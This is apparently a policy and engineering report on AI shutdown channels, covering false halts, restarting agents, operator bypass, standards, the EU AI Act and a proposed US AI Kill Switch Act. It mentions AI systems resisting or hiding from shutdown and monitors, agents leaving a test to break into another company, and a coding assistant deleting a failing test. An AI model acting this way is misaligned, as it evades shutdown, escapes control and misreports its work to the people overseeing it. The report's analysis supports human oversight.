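More frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in a halt, but saving them takes time. The usual guide is the Young/Daly formula, which gives the best interval between checkpoints as √(2δM), where δ is the time needed to save a checkpoint and M is the average time between failures. Lablup's cluster took about 18 seconds to save and failed about every 56 hours, which gives an interval of 45 minutes, a third of the one in use. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports saving a checkpoint at every training step while slowing training by less than 0.9%. An abrupt halt would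 then destroy almost no work.

Occasional false halts add little to the interruptions that large jobs already have. One a month would have increased the number of interruptions in Llama 3's training by about 0.4%, and Meta spent more than 90% of the time on useful training despite the interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues report newer Meta data for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training.

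Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to recover, leaving as little as 44% of the time for training. This may be pessimistic, because the smaller job's failure rate would imply one failure every 50 minutes if each server holds eight GPUs. They divide the job into replicas so that the others keep training while one recovers. This would limit the damage if a faulty licence stopped a single chip, but an order to halt the whole cluster would still stop every replica.

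### Live services and half-finished tasks

Halting a live service by mistake loses no training progress, but it leaves customers without the service until it restarts. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, security executives advise companies to list the processes that depend on each model and prepare an alternative for the most important processes. Smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models, so a false halt could affect many of them at once.

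Requests can also pile up during the outage. If 100 arrive each second and the service can handle 120, an hour's outage leaves 360,000 waiting, and the service needs five hours to clear them. Deleting requests that nobody needs any more would shorten the queue.

A training job can return to its last checkpoint and repeat the lost steps without harm. Restarting an agent is harder because restoring a checkpoint does not undo the agent's completed actions. The agent may pay an invoice twice, for example, if the checkpoint predates the first payment.

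The agent's software should therefore record each action before attempting it and again when the outside service confirms it. If only the first entry exists, the operator has to ask the service whether the action went through. Giving each payment a unique number helps too, because the bank can reject a second request with the same number. Suppose 1,000 agents each act every 30 seconds and wait two seconds for confirmation. Halting them all at once would leave about 67 actions in doubt, and checking them at ten minutes each would take about 11 hours of staff time.

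The agent may also reason badly after an interruption. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tested five families of models on four kinds of task, cutting their reasoning short or changing the information midway. Models that did well without interruption did not necessarily do well when interrupted. The study did not cover half-finished actions in outside systems, but its results are a reason to give a restarted agent a fresh summary of its task and what has changed, and to check its first few actions.

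### Measuring the false-halt rate

The false-halt rate is the number of false halts divided by the total time the systems ran. If 20 clusters run for a year and have six false halts, the rate is 0.3 per cluster per year. Some halts will remain unexplained, so the team should report a range. If three more halts have no known cause, the rate is between 0.3 and 0.45. Even after 20 cluster-years without a false halt, the true rate could be as high as 0.15 a year, by the standard rule that the 95% upper limit is about three divided by the period observed.

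The team should also count false halts by server and by verifier, since a few machines may cause most of them. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from large jobs, although operators made many of these exclusions as a precaution.

The team also needs drills, because logs cannot show whether a cluster would shut down on a genuine order or how well staff would handle a false one. Few organisations seem ready for such drills. ITPro cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

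Such drills could follow the example of Meta's engineers, who deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in dozens of training jobs to test a diagnostic tool. The tool identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time. A halt-channel team could similarly introduce expired keys, garbled orders and missed renewals, mixed with valid orders, without telling the staff on shift which is which. It would record how often the staff diagnosed the cause correctly and how long each stage of the recovery took.

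Stopping a large training run for a drill is expensive, but the team can use stops that would happen anyway. Llama 3's training had 47 planned interruptions in 54 days. ByteDance engineers manually restarted training jobs 9,582 times in three months, mostly to change code or settings. Sending the halt order through the real channel for some planned stops would test the channel at almost no extra cost.

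### Why operators bypass a channel

After repeated false halts, operators are probably most tempted to disconnect the channel while they are trying to get the system running again. The best available evidence comes from factory safety devices. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers, surveyed 839 people, mostly safety specialists, between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that workers had bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and for particular tasks on the rest. Asked when this happened most, 63.3% named troubleshooting and clearing faults.

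These figures are estimates by volunteers, and they concern guards and light barriers more than remote stops. The survey did not measure false alarms separately, but it suggests that people bypass protection when it interferes with their work, and a shutdown channel with frequent false halts would interfere in the same way. Half the respondents knew of an accident or near accident that a bypass had caused.

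Where managers tolerated bypassing safeguards, workers had done so on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, which suggests that management matters. Design matters too, because many machines have no safe mode for troubleshooting, so workers cannot do the job without defeating the safety device (KANBrief, 2012). A cluster could have a diagnostic mode that runs small test jobs with no outside connection and keeps the halt channel active.

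Bypassing the shutdown channel after a false halt can cost more than the halt itself. Suppose each false halt has a 5% chance of leading operators to disconnect the channel for 30 days. With the earlier figures of a one-in-ten chance each year of needing an urgent stop and $200m for missing it, each false halt adds about $82,000 in expected losses, nearly three times the $29,000 of wasted computing in the example above. When engineers need to disconnect the channel, the software can reconnect it automatically after a few hours, and someone can stand by in the meantime with another way to cut the power.

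## What standards and laws specify

A complete specification for a halt channel states who may stop the system, how the system responds to a valid, missing, wrong or forged credential, how fast it must stop, what safe state it must reach, who may restart it and how often the company tests all this. Machinery standards settle several of these points, but AI laws settle far fewer and mostly concern who has the power to order a halt.

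### A specification for one cluster

The table gives an example for an invented cluster that runs a large model for paying customers. The cluster obeys halt orders and must also renew an operating permission.

| Point to settle | Rule for this cluster |
|---|---|
| Who may halt it | Any one of ten named employees, each with a key that can only stop the cluster; anyone on site can press a button |
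| Valid halt order | Halt |
| Order with no signature, or one that matches no known key | Keep running and alert the duty officer |
| Order signed with an expired key | Halt |
| Order signed with a key reported stolen | Slow down and phone the key's owner |
| Replayed order | Keep running and alert the duty officer |
| Permission not renewed | Retry every half hour, slow down after six hours, halt after 24 |
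| Signed refusal of permission | Halt |
| Time limits | Accept no new requests after five seconds and reach the safe state within two minutes; otherwise a separate switch cuts the power |
| Safe state | Processors off, scheduled tasks cancelled, access to outside tools revoked, model and logs saved |
| Restart | Three of five managers approve, after someone has recorded the cause |
| Tests | A harmless test order every week and after every key change; a real halt every three months |

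Under the thresholds worked out earlier, the system keeps running if the chance that a doubtful order is genuine is below about 0.1%, slows down if it is between 0.1% and 4%, and halts if it is higher. Anyone can send an unsigned message, so very few will be genuine. An order signed with an expired key comes from somebody who holds that key, most likely an employee who missed the last key change. If the owner has reported the key stolen, the order probably comes from the thief, but the owner may have recovered the key and be using it in an emergency.

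A company with cheaper failures, or more forgeries, would choose different rules but would still have to fill in every row.

### Machines and chemical plants

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop removes power from the moving parts immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on. ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, allows only categories 0 and 1, and the designer chooses between them after assessing the risks. The example cluster makes a category 1 stop, because it saves the model and cancels scheduled tasks before its processors lose power. Its backup switch makes a category 0 stop.

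ISO 13850 requires the emergency stop to be available at all times and to override the machine's other functions. It needs no rule for bad credentials because anyone within reach can press the button.

Radio controls are closer to a remote halt channel. Under IEC 60204-1, a machine with wireless controls must stop automatically if it loses contact for longer than a time the designer sets from the risk assessment. In effect, the machine has permission to run only while the radio link is working, plus a short grace period. Under the EU's machinery regulation, which applies from January 2027, a failed or faulty wireless connection must not create a hazard, and mobile machines under remote control must stop if no confirming signal arrives within a specified time. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, though the manufacturer decides how.

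These rules suit machines that are safest when still. Chemical plants have a more flexible standard, IEC 61511. Shutdown valves commonly move to the safe position when power fails, an arrangement engineers call de-energise to trip, but Perez points out that IEC 61511 does not require this. Some equipment, such as a system that floods a room with fire-suppressing gas, needs power to trip because an accidental trip would be dangerous or expensive. IEC 61511 permits this design if the designer monitors the wiring for faults and provides backup power.

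A cluster that runs until it receives a valid halt order has the same weakness as the gas system, because a broken link disables the stop with no outward sign. By analogy with IEC 61511, its owner should monitor the link continuously and raise an alarm if the link fails. AI law contains no equivalent rule.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

When the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, article 14(4)(e) will require that a human overseer can interrupt such a system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The provider that supplies the system must build in the procedure, and the deployer that uses the system must assign the overseers. Another article requires a deployer to suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents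 a risk.

Perez notes that the Act does not define a safe state or explain how a system should reach one. Article 14(4)(e) also has no rule on credentials. A provider could apparently comply with a button that anyone can press, or with one that works only after a successful login and so would fail during a login outage.

No public authority has the power to trigger a shutdown itself. National authorities can order a recall, which may include disabling a system already in use, but a non-compliant operator can have up to 15 working days to act. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are better suited to a product with a persistent defect than to an agent that is currently causing damage.

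### Seven binding instruments out of forty

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping.

| Instrument | Who can order or must carry out the stop | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The deployer and its overseers; authorities can order withdrawal or recall | A risk to health, safety or rights, or a breach of the Act |
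| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can demand a shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister can order an operator to end a violation | A finding that the operator breached its safety duties |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers; state agencies can also require suspension | A serious incident |
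| China, generative AI measures (2023) | The provider; regulators can suspend the service | Illegal content; refusal to correct it |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | The provider; regulators can stop the service | A major security threat; refusal to make corrections |
| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer disabled the labelling of AI-generated content |

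Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide for stopping the AI system itself. The others stop a service or one customer's use of it. Perez regards Vietnam's division of responsibilities as the most complete of any national law in the survey. Korea spreads its emergency power across the whole central government, with no organisation dedicated to it, and a company can refuse a demand if it has good cause. Doubt about whether the demand was genuine might count as good cause, but Perez's account of the law does not settle this.

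The laws also cover only some of the places where someone could halt an agent. Perez lists six: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. A different company may control each one, and stopping the model does not cancel instructions the agent has already sent. None of the instruments in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, or provides for a coordinated halt at several places.

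Developers' own policies do not require a shutdown mechanism. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit to delaying or withholding a model's development or release in some circumstances, but none of their frameworks provides for halting a model that is already running. Microsoft, in its general standard, asks developers to explain how overseers can interrupt a system but does not require them to build that ability. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, recommends controls and audits but has no provision for stopping a system.

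### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would give the US government an explicit power to halt a running AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House in July 2026. According to the sponsor's text, it would cover AI systems that took more than $100m of computing to develop, if the company running them offers them to outside users and earned at least $500m from them in the previous calendar year. If the revenue test applies to each system separately, it could exempt a company's newest model, which earned nothing the year before. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could close that gap.

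Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to issue rules requiring each company to be able to stop the model from answering requests, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would have to consider milder steps, such as throttling the system, disabling a single capability or moving dependent services to an earlier version. It would also have to weigh the risk that a halt would disrupt critical infrastructure.

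The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100m of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
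- a loss of control, which covers any case where the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The first item is not limited to interference by the AI system, so it could include a person who blocks a genuine halt order.

After an order, the company would have to save the model and its operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would have to verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means. This resembles checking a cluster's acknowledgement against a separate power meter. The company would have to take its steps "as soon as practicable", but the bill sets no time limit in minutes or hours for the halt itself.

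A company that objected to the order would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary, and would have to keep the system halted in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. A company that petitioned at the last moment could therefore have its system halted for a week before the petition was decided. For a service that earned the minimum $500m a year, that would cost about $9.6m in revenue. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The penalty for disobeying the order could reach $20m a day, compared with $2m a day for other violations.

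The bill has no provision on how a company should confirm that an emergency order is genuine. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would have no switch of its own, because the company would carry out the order. So two checks have to succeed: the company must establish that the order came from the Secretary, and the cluster must then accept the company's own halt order.

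The penalties make the first check important. Suppose a false halt costs the company $2m and disobeying a genuine order for one day costs it $20m. On those figures alone, it should obey any order with more than about a 9% chance of being genuine, so a convincing forgery would often work. A call to a number agreed in advance would usually establish within minutes whether the order is genuine. The department could require this in its rules, or recommend it in the voluntary shutdown standards that the bill requires it to publish within 180 days.

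A failure of the second check might go unpunished. Under the bill, a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose cluster rejected a genuine order because of an outdated key could claim this exception, even if the missed halt had done great damage. The bill doesn't require drills that would reveal such a fault beforehand. It also doesn't specify who must approve a restart or how an order ends, other than by a successful challenge.

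Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. The article also notes that the bill covers only incidents outside "structured testing", but the Hugging Face intrusion that preceded it began during a test involving an unreleased OpenAI model. The government could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they broke into another company, but the bill's text doesn't make clear which reading is right.

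### Other proposals in Washington and London

Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the US commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials could act before any harm occurred, but their prediction might be wrong. A third proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the federal standards institute, NIST, write guidelines for tracking AI agents and verifying who built them. Its sponsors had announced the bill but not introduced it by mid-September. Knowing who built an agent would help an official send a halt order to the right company.

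California nearly adopted a broader requirement in 2024 with S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training run and every derivative they controlled, and to describe in advance the conditions for a shutdown. According to Perez, no instrument now in force requires that description.

In Britain, members of both houses of Parliament have tried to add a power to halt AI systems to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the version from Labour MP Alex Sobel, which 11 MPs supported but the government did not. It would let a minister shut down an AI system or a whole data centre that posed a catastrophic risk. Data-centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. After a halt, they would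 have to reduce the risk and start monitoring for incidents before resuming.

Sobel's proposal covers tests and restart, which the American bill omits. Unlike the bill, it would also require the government to give as much notice as possible so that the operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. Notice reduces the risk of a false halt but gives a dangerous system more time to run.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, who welcomed the idea but argued that Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers already gives other countries an effective kill switch over its infrastructure. The June 2026 directive, for example, cut off British users of two American models, and a power to halt systems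 in Britain would not have prevented it.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied what happens when AI systems cause harm, using 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a nonprofit. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified each incident under rules Perez had fixed in advance, and Perez resolved their disagreements by a set procedure. Excluding cases in which AI was incidental left 1,213 incidents.

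In 972 of these cases, about 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system while the harm was under way. Of the 241 stops, 76 were companies' own decisions, 58 were government orders, 41 were court orders, and 34 were cut-offs by platforms or cloud providers. Only 32 were automatic cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch in the usual sense.

Perez found that in 340 of the 972 cases, a means of stopping was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, something needed for a stop was missing, and in 506 of those it was legal or institutional authority rather than technology. But among agentic systems, the systems a halt channel is mainly for, technology was the missing element in 30 of 35 cases.

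The 80% figure is less alarming than it looks. The database collects reported harms, so it largely misses dangers that a prompt halt prevented. Many of the harms also happened too quickly to interrupt, including a fatal Tesla crash and a case in which a security robot hit a small child in a shopping centre, then went back on patrol. Perez also does not count it as a stop when a company withdraws a system after the harm is complete.

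The finding about missing authority is weaker still. The two models' answers matched in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez also classified deepfakes and similar material as a legal gap, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. A reader who thinks the main obstacle is the difficulty of screening such content would classify many of those cases as technical. The database records harm done by AI systems, so it contains little evidence of how often people stop systems wrongly.

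### Who should hold the power

Supporters of a government halt power mainly worry about delay. ControlAI campaigns for stricter regulation, and its *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. A regulator might also need to stop several companies at once, and has no infrastructure to do so. Lieu makes the related point that AI now takes actions as well as answering questions.

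In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a power to solve a cyber intrusion immediately. The Hugging Face case supports him to some extent, because an official would not have known which company to order to stop until OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents. However, the bill would also require companies to stay able to shut down their systems, which would be useful even if the government never issued an order. Thierer replies that companies might treat the legal minimum as enough and stop competing on safety.

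He also expects officials to misuse the power or cause unforeseen problems. The bill's definition of a loss of control gives some reason for concern. It might cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault, because the assistant is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The government's response would have to be proportionate, but the Secretary would be the first to judge whether it was, and the system could stay halted while the company objected.

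The June directive shows that the government can already force a shutdown without a law written for the purpose. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the US has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it. The AI Kill Switch Act would create a shutdown power with written limits, requiring a finding that an incident had occurred, a report to Congress and a route to court, but it would not repeal the export-control powers that officials used in June. Klaassen and Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) calls it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

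Congress could limit wrongful halts by making emergency orders expire. An order might lapse after 72 hours unless the Secretary renewed it and gave the company fresh reasons. Officials could still act within minutes, but a mistaken order would not stay in force just because nobody had answered a petition. Once an order lapsed, the company could restart the system with its own managers' approval. Officials might miss the deadline during a real emergency, so they would need a reminder well before the order expired, and more than one official would need authority to renew it.
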